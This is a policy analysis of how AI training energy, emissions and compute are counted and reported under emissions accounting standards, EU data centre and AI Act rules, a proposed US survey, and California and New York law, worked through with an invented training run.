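The location of a data centre affects its emissions more than almost anything a developer does inside it. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) gives rough grid rates of 20 grams of CO₂ per kWh for Sweden, 350 for Germany and 700 for Poland. At those rates, the invented run's 14.0 GWh would cause 280 tonnes of emissions in Sweden and 9,800 tonnes in Poland. Under the AI Act, developers report energy use but not emissions, so the documentation would show the same figure for both runs. The foundation, an industry body that promotes its own emissions standard, criticises this but concedes that kilowatt-hours are easier to verify and to compare across borders. A regulator that collects both energy use and location can work out the emissions itself.

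These are location-based figures. Market-based figures often depend on certificates. Renewable power generators receive a certificate for each megawatt-hour they produce and can sell it separately from the electricity. The buyer "retires" the certificate, so nobody else can use it, and counts a megawatt-hour of its own consumption as clean. With 14,000 certificates, the hypothetical developer could report zero emissions from electricity even on the Polish grid, if the rules accept those certificates there.

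Most companies match certificates to consumption over a year, so solar power from a June afternoon can cover a December night. Hourly matching prevents this by counting only power generated in the same hour it is consumed. The invented cluster runs around the clock. If all its certificates come from solar farms that generate for twelve hours a day, at most 7.0 GWh of its consumption coincides with their output. At 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the other 7.0 GWh adds 2,800 tonnes of emissions to a report that would show zero under annual matching.

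Cloud companies can also shift emissions between products on paper by assigning their clean power to the product that attracts the most attention. The white paper proposes that they spread clean power across all workloads in proportion to consumption and disclose their method.

The main rules for counting energy and emissions come from the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, a standard-setting organisation, which sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers fuel the company burns itself, Scope 2 the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 the rest of its supply chain. A data centre operator counts emissions from its grid electricity under Scope 2, while a bank that rents a chatbot counts the same emissions under Scope 3. The 2015 Scope 2 guidance requires location-based figures and, where a company has contracts or certificates, market-based figures.

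In October 2025 the organisation proposed stricter rules for the market-based figure. Large companies would have to match clean power to their consumption hour by hour, using sources that could plausibly deliver it to them. Smaller companies could keep matching annually, and a legacy clause would protect existing contracts. For unmatched consumption, companies would use the emission rate of electricity nobody else had claimed or, if no such figure existed, a fossil-fuel rate.

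The consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses, and support for both changes was low, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reports that 22% of respondents, and only 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching. Many opponents argued that the market-based method describes what a company buys, so it needs no physical link to the electricity the company uses. They also expected higher costs to discourage companies from buying clean power at all. Supporters answered that purchases finance new clean capacity only if they match when and where the buyer uses power. Gavin McCormick of WattTime, a nonprofit, told Trellis that a cheaper option would have more impact. The article also describes a proposal to recognise investment in clean power on fossil-heavy grids, even where the company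 has no operations.

In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's standards board asked its working group to develop several market-based approaches, so hourly matching may survive as one of them. The timetable is uncertain. In July, Argus Media, in *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026), expected a second consultation before the end of the year and a new standard in 2027. Three weeks later, Nellissery and Todea (2026) wrote in *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback* that the consultation was not expected until the second quarter of 2027.

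Some companies will have to report hourly data sooner. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which sets standards for corporate climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now. But its new standard will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation each hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026). The tools to do this exist, and Google already tracks its clean energy with hourly certificates, according to *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026).

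### On-site gas and hardware

Grid emission rates don't work for a data centre that generates its own power. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites a count in which roughly 30% of planned US data centre capacity would have on-site generation, nearly three quarters of it from natural gas. Suppose the grid where the hypothetical run takes place emits 50 grams per kWh, but the run draws all its power from on-site gas turbines that emit 500. Applying the grid rate would give 700 tonnes, when the run actually emitted 7,000.

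If the operator owns the on-site gas turbines, their emissions count as its Scope 1, so its Scope 2 can be zero no matter how much gas it burns. If another company owns the turbines and sells the operator power under contract, the emissions count as the operator's market-based Scope 2, and there is no convention for allocating them to the customers of an AI service. A regulator therefore needs figures for both scopes and the share of power generated on site.

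Making the hardware causes emissions before anyone switches it on. The Green Software Foundation's formula gives each job a share based on how long it reserves the equipment and how much of it:

job's share = total hardware emissions × (time reserved ÷ lifespan) × (equipment reserved ÷ equipment available)

Nvidia puts the manufacturing emissions of an H100 card at 164 kilograms, so 16,000 cards account for about 2,600 tonnes. All of them are reserved for the run for 21.7 days, or 1.5% of an assumed four-year life, so the run's share is 39 tonnes. Servers, racks, networking and the building add 25–40% according to the white paper, bringing the total to around 50 tonnes. If the chips are idle for half their lives and the developer assigns the emissions for that time to the working hours, the total doubles to about 100 tonnes.

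Fifty tonnes of hardware emissions is less than 1% of the run's total on the 400-gram grid and about 7% on the 50-gram grid. If certificates bring electricity emissions to zero, hardware makes up the entire total. That partly explains why the estimates of hardware's share cited by the Green Software Foundation range from around 10% to more than 60% of a data centre's lifetime emissions. The other reason is poor data, since many manufacturers publish no figures.

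### What customers want from model providers

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, published in August 2026, is for companies that buy AI services and have to estimate their share of the emissions. It offers three methods, depending on what the customer knows. The crudest multiplies spending by the data-processing industry's average emissions per unit of spending. The second multiplies input and output tokens by default energy figures, then by PUE and the grid's emissions rate, and adds emissions from hardware and training. The third uses the provider's own figures.

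The white paper applies all three methods to an invented financial company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model. The company's estimated emissions are 13.4 tonnes based on spending, 9.1 tonnes based on tokens and national averages, and 5.4 tonnes based on tokens and more detailed inputs. They are 4.5 tonnes when Google's published figures are used in place of the provider's. Training accounts for about a third of the 5.4 tonnes, but its share could range from 5% to 83%, depending on how many tokens the model processes in its lifetime.

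Two of the defaults need correcting. The default energy per token comes from Google's 0.24 Wh figure, which already includes the building's overhead. The formula then multiplies by PUE, which counts that overhead twice and inflates the electricity estimate by about 10%.

The training default of 10,000 tonnes per model is based on Meta's documentation for Llama 3.3 70B, which the white paper cites for a figure of 11,390 tonnes from 7.0 million chip-hours. At 700 watts, those chip-hours use 4.9 GWh, which would cause about 1,700 tonnes at the US average rate. To reach 11,390 tonnes, the grid would have had to emit 2,300 grams per kWh, more than three times the rate in Poland. Luccioni and colleagues attribute the 11,390 tonnes to the whole Llama 3 family, which is much more plausible. Meta's documentation therefore doesn't support the default, though 10,000 tonnes may still suit larger models,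 since the invented run reaches 5,600 tonnes on a grid emitting 400 grams per kWh.

To replace such defaults, the white paper asks model providers for the following figures:

| Priority | Figures |
|---|---|
| Essential | Model family; energy per 1,000 tokens; location-based and market-based emissions per million tokens; region where the servers are |
| Important | Separate energy figures for input and output tokens; training emissions per million tokens; share of on-site generation; PUE; period measured and expiry date |
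| Optional | Hardware emissions; method used; outside assurance; water use |

Providers should refresh the figures within two quarters. The white paper argues that disclosure is in their interest, because better data has usually shown a smaller footprint than outsiders estimated. It puts inference ahead of training because customers can use inference figures to choose a smaller model or a cleaner region, and because providers guard their training data more closely.

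A regulator would probably rank some of these figures differently. On-site generation can change emissions tenfold, as in the gas example, so it is essential to report. Outside assurance is optional in a voluntary scheme, but a provider that chooses its own boundary, allocation method and certificates can lower its reported figure considerably without using less electricity.

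## Collecting energy data from data centres

A government that wants energy figures from data centres has to decide who must report, above what size of data centre, what they report, how often and to which authority, and who may see the results. The EU settled these questions in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which fills in the details of its Energy Efficiency Directive. The United States is a few years behind. On 27 November 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey called Form EIA-872, described in Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026).

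| Choice | EU scheme | Proposed US survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | The data centre's operator | About 1,400 respondents |
| Size | 500 kW of installed IT power | 1 MW of IT design capacity |
| Items | 24 indicators plus basic facts about the site | Energy use and site characteristics; no list of questions yet |
| How often | Yearly, by 15 May, for the previous calendar year | Yearly, for the previous year |
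| To whom | A national scheme or the EU database | EIA |
| Who sees the result | The Commission and the host country see each site; the public sees totals and averages | EIA sees each site; the public sees aggregates |

### What operators file in the EU

The EU threshold is based on the combined power ratings of the servers, storage and network equipment in the building, not the power they actually draw. Cooling doesn't count. The invented cluster, at 22.4 MW, is about 45 times the threshold. An operator files separately for each site, even if all its sites are in the same country.

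Eighteen of the 24 indicators cover energy and sustainability. They include total energy use, IT energy use, water use, reused heat, and renewable energy from certificates, long-term contracts and on-site generators. Two indicators measure server and storage capacity, and four measure data traffic. The Commission uses these figures to calculate PUE and three similar ratios for water, reused heat and renewable energy. Operators must keep a record of their meters and measurement points for at least ten years.

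None of the indicators concerns AI. If the invented cluster ran all year at the same power as during the training run, its operator would report 196 GWh of IT energy and 235 GWh in total. The training run would account for 6% of each figure, but the Commission could not identify it from those totals. The indicator closest to a measure of compute is server capacity, which operators take from a standard server benchmark. Consultants who reviewed the scheme for the Commission warned that this indicator may not capture the performance of servers built around GPUs, the chips that do most AI work.

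The annual deadline also makes the data old. A figure for January is more than 16 months old by the time the operator has to file it, and the IEA estimates that AI-focused data centres increased their electricity use by half in 2025. The delay matters little for comparing the efficiency of buildings, but grid planners need more recent data.

For the first round, due in September 2024, the European Commission let operators leave out 11 of the indicators if they had technical reasons and explained them. The 11 included total energy and IT energy, so an operator could comply without reporting any energy use. The allowance covered only that round, so the filings due in May 2025 and May 2026 should have fewer gaps.

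### Servers that belong to someone else

In a colocation data centre, the operator sells space, power and cooling, and customers install their own servers. Colocation sites made up 54% of those that reported in the first round. The operator can measure the servers' energy at the UPS without help from customers. But it may not know what equipment is in their racks, and it needs this information to report installed power and server capacity.

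The regulation gives operators several options when they lack data. They may collect the data from customers through an anonymous internal system. If they have capacity data for servers that account for at least 90% of the new servers' installed power, they may extrapolate to the rest. In the first two rounds, operators without enough data on server and storage capacity could instead estimate the share of floor area their figures covered. Operators that can't determine installed power may report the maximum IT load the building can support.

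Reporting the maximum power a building can support, rather than the power its customers have installed, makes a half-empty building look bigger than it is. If those figures are 4 MW and 2 MW, reporting the maximum doubles the site's apparent capacity and halves its apparent rate of use. Operators have to state which figure they are reporting, so an analyst can at least tell the two apart.

The regulation lets operators ask customers for data but doesn't oblige customers to provide it. Many contracts also forbid operators to pass on a customer's data without consent. Making customers file instead would multiply the number of reports, and customers don't know how much energy the cooling uses. A simpler remedy would be to require customers to give operators the data needed for the form. Germany's existing duty instead requires operators to give information to customers.

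### What the first round produced

For the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), the consultancy EY and the research institutes AIT and Borderstep analysed the 2024 filings. They found that 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres had reported, or 35%. Some sources give 36%, including *What we’ve learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* by the Green Web Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for a fossil-free internet. Participation varied greatly between countries.

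| Country | Estimated data centres | Reporting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Romania | 59 | 0 | 0% |
| All 27 countries | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Germany supplied 44% of all reports, and without it the EU's participation rate falls to 25%. Six countries contributed no usable data. One of them, Estonia, sent figures for three data centres, but as ranges, and the consultants left them out.

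Nobody knows what share of the operators obliged to report did so, and it could be below 35% or well above it. The estimate of 2,199 sites comes largely from a commercial directory in which operators list themselves voluntarily, so it misses some sites. It also includes some that are too small to have to report. Of the 770 sites that reported, only 608 gave a capacity above 500 kW. The others were smaller or gave no capacity, and some of the small ones were German sites that have to report under the national threshold of 300 kW.

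No EU country could supply a full count of the data centres on its territory. An authority can't remind operators to file if it doesn't know which ones must. The Green Web Foundation also knew of no consequences for operators who failed to report.

Some of the data was missing for practical reasons. According to the European Commission's assessment, Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late, Ireland struggled to set up a collection system, and operators had trouble uploading figures for many sites at once. These problems should fade with practice. The colocation problem will probably last longer, because it comes from contracts and ownership.

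Operators who did file mostly answered the main questions. About 97% gave a valid figure for total energy and 96% for IT energy, even though they could have omitted both. More entries were missing or invalid for backup generator energy (22%) and waste heat temperature (27%).

The consultants checked whether the answers were plausible by dividing each site's annual energy by its installed power, which gives the number of hours the site would have had to run at full power to use that much. Some sites came out above 8,760 hours, the number in a year, and others came out below 50. This test flagged 183 sites, but the consultants counted only 151 as potentially unreliable across all their tests and judged 76.8% reliable. If a reliable site has to pass every test, at least 183 should have been counted as potentially unreliable, so the 76.8% is probably too high.

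An even simpler test required a site's energy use in kilowatt-hours to be numerically at least as large as its installed power in kilowatts. Any site passes after one hour at full power. About 21 of the 756 sites tested still failed, most likely because somebody entered the wrong unit.

A few such errors can badly distort an average. The average installed IT power in the first round was 17,075 kW, but the median was 1,287 kW. With average IT energy of 15.5 GWh, the average power figure would mean that equipment ran at a tenth of its rated power over the year. The medians for power and energy imply half, which is more believable. A single 5 MW site that entered its power in watts instead of kilowatts would raise the EU average by more than 6,000 kW. The consultants were preparing automatic warnings for the EU database to alert operators as soon as they enter an implausible number. These warnings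 cost little and would catch most errors of this kind, but they can't catch false numbers that are plausible.

The median site that reported used 8.0 GWh in all of 2023, while the invented training run uses 14.0 GWh in 21.7 days. Only 55 of the reporting sites were in the top size class, above 10 MW, where the invented cluster belongs. A few missing filings from that class could therefore change a country's total far more than a hundred missing filings from small sites.

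The first round had faults, but the Green Web Foundation points out that its data don't support large cloud companies' argument that Europe's small data centres were hugely wasteful, with PUEs well above 2 or 3. The average PUE was 1.64 for sites between 500 kW and 1 MW and 1.21 for sites above 10 MW, so the smaller sites were less efficient, but by much less than the companies had argued. These averages need some caution, because operators with embarrassing figures may have been the ones who didn't report.

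The foundation also found that about 70% of the renewable energy operators reported came from certificates, about 29% from long-term contracts, and less than 0.5% from on-site generators. The form has no question about whether operators match certificates to consumption by the year or by the hour.

### The American survey

EIA approached 50 data centres for an earlier pilot study, which it reported on in 2021, and only 9 responded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*.

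In March 2026 the agency tried again with three voluntary pilots. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies that operate data centres in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC area, and asked each to report on at least one data centre. Companies in the two states received a web questionnaire, while staff interviewed those around the capital in person. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, the site, its servers and its cooling.

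On the day EIA launched the pilots, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley wrote to support a mandatory annual survey. Their letter, which Warren's office published, cites a 1974 law that lets the agency require data from major energy consumers. In its reply of 9 April, EIA (2026) said it planned to develop a mandatory survey after a second set of pilots in at least three more states. The agency expected to finish both sets by 30 September. The pilots had to be voluntary because EIA ran them under a general clearance that doesn't let it require responses. EIA used them to test the questions, and their results don't count as official statistics.

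A new federal survey also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, a process that the Congressional Research Service (2026) says takes months. The November notice for Form EIA-872 is a step in that process. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the White House's budget office still has to approve the form. EIA wants to run the survey in 2027.

The notice estimates the total burden at 12,200 hours a year for 1,400 respondents, or 8.7 hours each. At the agency's rate of $94.94 an hour, a response costs about $830. That is very little for the operator of a megawatt-scale building, so cost is a weak objection.

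The bigger uncertainty is whether operators must respond. Voltgrid News reports that the notice doesn't specify this, although EIA told the senators in April that it was planning a mandatory survey. If the form were voluntary and operators responded at the same rate as in the earlier pilot, EIA would receive about 250 of the 1,400 responses. The EU's experience suggests that a legal requirement to respond won't be enough on its own.

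EIA's threshold of 1 MW is twice the EU's, but it probably excludes little capacity. In the first EU round, 597 sites reported a size class above 500 kW, and 140 of them were between 500 kW and 1 MW. A 1 MW threshold would therefore have exempted nearly a quarter of these sites. But the 140 would account for only 11% of the 597 sites' capacity even if they were all at the top of their size class and every larger site was at the bottom of its own. For an authority that mainly wants to know total electricity use, 1 MW is a sensible starting threshold.

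Congress has meanwhile created a second way to collect the data. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act requires EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, which utilities already file every year. Patel's *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump* (2026) describes the act as mostly an overhaul of federal permitting for energy and infrastructure. President Trump signed it on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026).

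A utility knows exactly how much electricity it sells to a site and has no reason to overstate the site's efficiency. But it doesn't know how much of that electricity reaches the servers, or how much power the site generates for itself. The second gap is serious because many planned US sites would generate their own power. Only the operator can supply these figures. EIA could still use utilities' customer records to list the sites and check which have responded. The EU had no such list.

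商傳媒 also describes a register of large electricity users, for which utilities must report customers of 50 MW or more. The hypothetical cluster draws about 27 MW, including cooling and losses. It would be in EIA's survey but not in the register, even though it can train a model above the EU's compute threshold in three weeks.

### Estimates in the meantime

Until EIA has measurements, American planners have to work with models. One model, supported by the Department of Energy, comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that US data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity. Their scenarios range from 9.5% to 15.3%, or roughly 520 to 840 TWh if total US consumption is the same in each. The difference is about two thirds of what all the world's data centres used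 in 2025.

The bottom-up model starts with the number of devices that manufacturers expect to ship, multiplies the number of each type by its estimated annual electricity use, and adds electricity for cooling, based on simulations of different buildings and climates. Smith and colleagues got their input data from three commercial research firms and also questioned equipment makers and data centre owners.

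Shipments are a good guide to how much equipment exists, but not to how heavily it is used. A model based on shipments might correctly count the 16,000 chips that the invented developer bought, but its energy estimate would still depend on how much power they draw. The servers use 196 GWh a year if each chip draws its full 1.4 kW throughout, and 118 GWh if the chips average 60% of that. A meter would measure the actual use, and metering even a sample of sites would let the laboratory correct its assumptions for the others.

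The estimate also fits badly with other projections. Subtracting the 2030 projection for China from the worldwide one leaves 226 TWh for all other countries, and the estimate is nearly three times that. A utility deciding on a new power line can't wait for forecasters to resolve the discrepancy.

### Who may see a single site's figures

The Energy Efficiency Directive originally required operators to publish their own data, except for trade secrets and other confidential business information. According to the Green Web Foundation, operators responded that the data were trade secrets. The delegated regulation then ensured that the Commission would still receive the figures, but kept them from everyone else.

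Article 5(5) of the regulation requires the European Commission and the member states to keep everything they receive about an individual data centre confidential. It also classes the information in advance as commercially sensitive under two laws on public access, one for EU documents and one for environmental information, so a request for a site's energy use will probably be refused. The directive's exception was narrower and protected only information that was actually secret. Article 5(5) covers the whole filing, including the site's name and location, which are often already public. On a strict reading, the Commission couldn't even publish a list of who has filed.

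The public gets totals and averages for each country and for the EU. Averages for one type or size of data centre within a country are published only if they cover at least three sites. The regulation sets no such minimum for a country's total energy use, so if a country has only one reporting site, its national total reveals that site's own figure. Croatia, Hungary, Latvia and Malta were each in this position in the first round. To avoid the problem, the consultants generally withheld data for countries with fewer than three reporting sites.

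In the United States, EIA would publish only aggregates under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. That law restricts data collected under a pledge of confidentiality to statistical purposes, so a regulator couldn't use a company's answers against it. Statisticians like such laws because people tend to answer more frankly when their answers can't be used against them. But the restriction is hard to reconcile with what the senators want. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) presented the survey as a way to hold data centre companies accountable for their effects on local communities, including their promises to pay a fair share of utility costs. National totals wouldn't show whether a particular company had kept its promises.

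The companies' case for confidentiality is stronger for AI than for most industries. Suppose the hypothetical developer has a building to itself, and the site's IT energy use over the 21.7 days of training, 11.7 GWh, became public. A rival who guessed that each chip draws 1.4 kW could work out that the training took about 8.3 million chip-hours. At a typical utilisation of 40%, that comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the developer's actual training compute. Colocation operators worry instead that the figures may reveal something about customers to whom they have promised secrecy.

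An annual figure reveals much less. The year's total of 196 GWh shows roughly how big the cluster is, which a rival could also guess from the grid connection, but not when the developer trained a model or for how long. If the building has several tenants, the total reveals even less. The companies' argument is therefore strong against publishing monthly data from single-tenant sites, but rather weak against publishing last year's total.

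Emissions law mostly overrides the same objection. The EU Emissions Trading System covers power stations, steelworks, cement plants and other large emitters, and its public register shows each installation's verified emissions every year. Cement makers could object just as strongly as data centre operators, because a kiln's emissions closely follow its output. One good reason for the difference is that each tonne has a price in a trading system, so every participant has an interest in seeing that the others have paid, while the EU's data centre scheme has so far only gathered information. That reason weakens once the figures are used to decide whether a site meets a legal standard.

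Secrecy also did little to encourage reporting in the first EU round. Operators had a legal guarantee that nobody outside government would see their figures, but by estimate most data centres still sent nothing. An authority could publish the names of the sites that filed without revealing any energy data, and journalists and customers could then ask the others why they hadn't. It could also publish each site's PUE and water use but withhold its total energy, or publish totals after two years or in broad bands, much like the ranges Estonia sent the Commission.

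## Collecting compute data from developers and cloud providers

A data centre's energy filing doesn't show which models its servers trained. A regulator who wants to know can ask either the developer that trained the model or the company that owns the chips. Sometimes these are the same company, as when Google trains its models on its own chips. Many other developers rent chips from a cloud provider, so suppose the hypothetical developer rents all 16,000 of its chips from one.

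| Information | Developer | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and training tokens | Knows | Doesn't know |
| Purpose of the computation | Knows | Can only infer it from patterns of use |
| Utilisation | Can measure it | Has rough signs, such as power draw |
| Chips rented and for how long | Knows | Knows |
| Chips rented from other companies | Knows | Doesn't know |
| Server energy and PUE | Knows only if the cloud provider shares them | Knows, or can ask the building's operator |

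Both companies know the number of chip-hours, which is 8.3 million for the invented run. The cloud provider can multiply that by the chips' peak speed to work out that its customer performed at most 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it can't tell whether the chips trained one model, trained ten or answered users' questions. The developer knows, but may have a motive to keep its estimate below a threshold.

Lawmakers have mostly put the reporting duty on developers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals that use training compute as a first filter for risky models. Chips are physical and come from few suppliers, so outsiders can detect and count them. The treaty proposals would start oversight at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The invented run exceeds all of these but falls far short of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that American lawmakers have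 preferred.

### Notification and documentation under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts by default as posing systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. Notification based on expected compute matters because training runs can be short. For example, a hypothetical run planned at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP passes the threshold on its nineteenth day and ends on its twenty-second. If the two weeks started only at the crossing, the notification could arrive ten days after training had finished. Instead, they start when the developer settles on the plan, because it then knows the model will pass the threshold.

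The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its compute, and the Commission decides. The act also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in this class without revealing trade secrets.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. In the factors for designation, the act mentions training energy only as one possible indicator of the amount of computation, alongside cost and training time. *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 summary by the law firm White & Case, overstates the role of energy consumption by listing it among the factors and concluding that developers have an extra reason to keep it low.

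A separate duty to prepare technical documentation applies to general-purpose models both above and below the threshold. Under Annex XI of the act, the documentation must include the computational resources used for training, the training time and the model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. A developer that doesn't know the energy consumption may base the figure on the computational resources used. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, so an open-source model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have no energy documentation.

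The developer sends the notification without waiting for a request, but keeps the documentation until the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) or a national authority asks for it. The authority must then follow confidentiality rules. Companies that build products on the model receive a different package of information, which the act doesn't require to include compute or energy. Annex XI therefore doesn't help a bank that rents a chatbot and wants to estimate its emissions.

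The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models. According to White & Case, developers have until 2 August 2027 to document models they launched before 2 August 2025. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

### The documentation form

Most large developers can use an existing format, the Model Documentation Form in the transparency chapter of the Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The form has fields for training time, training compute, training energy in megawatt-hours and the methods used to obtain the figures. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, after 13 independent experts had drafted it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose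 Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

For inference, the form requires the number of operations the model needs for a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. The drafters did not ask for the energy used because inference energy depends on hardware and other factors outside the model. But regulators can't tell from a FLOP count for one task how often people use the model. The invented model needs about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for 100,000 tokens regardless of how many users it has.

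The code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Both must still document their models under the act, but they can choose the format, so the AI Office may find their figures harder to compare.

### Missing energy data

The form lets developers leave out training energy if they can't estimate it because they lack "critical information from compute or hardware provider". The Green Software Foundation, which quotes this wording, calls the exemption a loophole.

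Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who had followed the AI Act's passage, made the same objection within weeks of the code's publication. He wanted the Commission to fix the exemption when it assessed whether the code was adequate (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). The Commission approved the code that August with the exemption in place. In October, Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. He argued that the exemption contradicts the act's binding text and makes the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

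The Commission told Lagodinsky that it could decide only whether the code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend part of it to match the act. He had also suggested that the Commission approve the code through an implementing act, which would give it general validity across the EU. That would make practice more uniform, but it would also give the exemption more authority if the Commission didn't correct the form first.

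On 19 February 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* lists as case 3162/2025/MIK. She asked the Commission to address the energy question itself, to explain why it could not assess individual elements of the code, and to say how it would decide on an implementing act. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* gives 20 March as the deadline for a first meeting.

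Anjinho closed the inquiry in October and encouraged the Commission to meet the AI Act's objectives for energy consumption data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). An ombudsman can't give the Commission orders, so the exemption remains until the Commission or the code's drafters change it.

The act's text better supports Lagodinsky's argument. If a developer doesn't know its energy use, the act already provides for an estimate from compute. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the rule the same way in *Energy and resource efficiency*.

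Such an estimate is nearly always possible. Even if the cloud provider refuses to share any power data, the hypothetical developer knows its chip-hours from its bills, so it can report the 5.8 GWh implied by the chips' power rating as a lower limit. If it doubles that to cover the rest of the server and applies the world average PUE, it gets 18.4 GWh. The true figure is 14.0 GWh. The range is wide, but it gives a regulator far more information than an empty field.

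The exemption makes sense for a few developers, such as one that pays for a managed service by the token and never learns which chips the service used, or one that trains on a custom chip whose maker publishes no power rating. Even these developers could enter a range based on FLOP and the efficiency of typical chips.

The code also states that adhering to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the act. A company that signed to gain certainty may therefore leave the energy field empty, satisfy the form and still break the law.

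The Commission can improve reporting without amending the code. Article 53(5) of the act empowers it to set methods for measuring and calculating the compute and energy listed in Annex XI, so that the documentation is comparable and verifiable. It could use that power to prescribe a default calculation for developers whose suppliers withhold data.

### The 2026 consultation

Euronews (2024) reported that Irina Orssich, the Commission's head of AI policy, said it was "hardly possible to measure" AI's energy use during negotiations on the act, and that negotiators had found no legally measurable way to express it. She added that the Commission was looking for benchmarks.

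In April 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on the subject, with a deadline of 15 May, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). It was open to companies that develop or deploy AI and to their suppliers of components and services. According to Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU*, the Commission used an anonymous questionnaire to ask registered participants whether companies could get the data they needed for training and inference, and which measures of AI performance were suitable.

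Performance measures matter because efficiency means energy per unit of useful output. A model that uses twice as much energy per token may still be more efficient if it solves a problem in a quarter of the tokens. Including suppliers was also sensible because they hold the information that developers may claim to lack.

The answers feed into a study commissioned by the European Commission, a planned measurement framework and possibly a label for AI energy use and emissions. The AI Office promised to publish a summary with aggregated results, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. The Ombudswoman's appeal came nearly five months after the deadline, which suggests the framework was still not close to ready. The EU amended the AI Act in the meantime, but the reasons given at the start of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)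 concern late standards for high-risk systems and burdens on companies.

A label that grades models would need much better data than Annex XI requires. A regulator can use a rough estimate of training energy with a stated range, but ranges of 5.8–18.4 GWh and 7–20 GWh overlap too much to justify giving two models different grades.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes both integer and floating-point operations, so developers can't avoid the threshold by switching number types. It also includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an earlier model. At 40% utilisation, the hypothetical cluster would take 181 days to reach the threshold.

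The law also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All developers above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report when they release a model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

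None of these documents has to include the model's training compute or energy use. Developers calculate their own FLOP to determine whether the law applies, and the state receives no figure it could check. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the Commission's 30% accuracy rule or its instructions on synthetic data. A developer that calculated 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP by one method and 1.2 × 10²⁶ by another could choose the lower figure without telling anyone.

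New York's RAISE Act started out with more triggers. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. It also covered models distilled from these if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which would have caught capable student models that took little compute to train. But costs are harder to establish than operation counts when a company trains on its own chips, because the cost depends on how the company spreads the chips' purchase price over several years.

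Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including a $500 million revenue threshold. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and file ownership statements with a new office in the state's financial regulator. Like California, New York doesn't require developers to report compute or energy figures.

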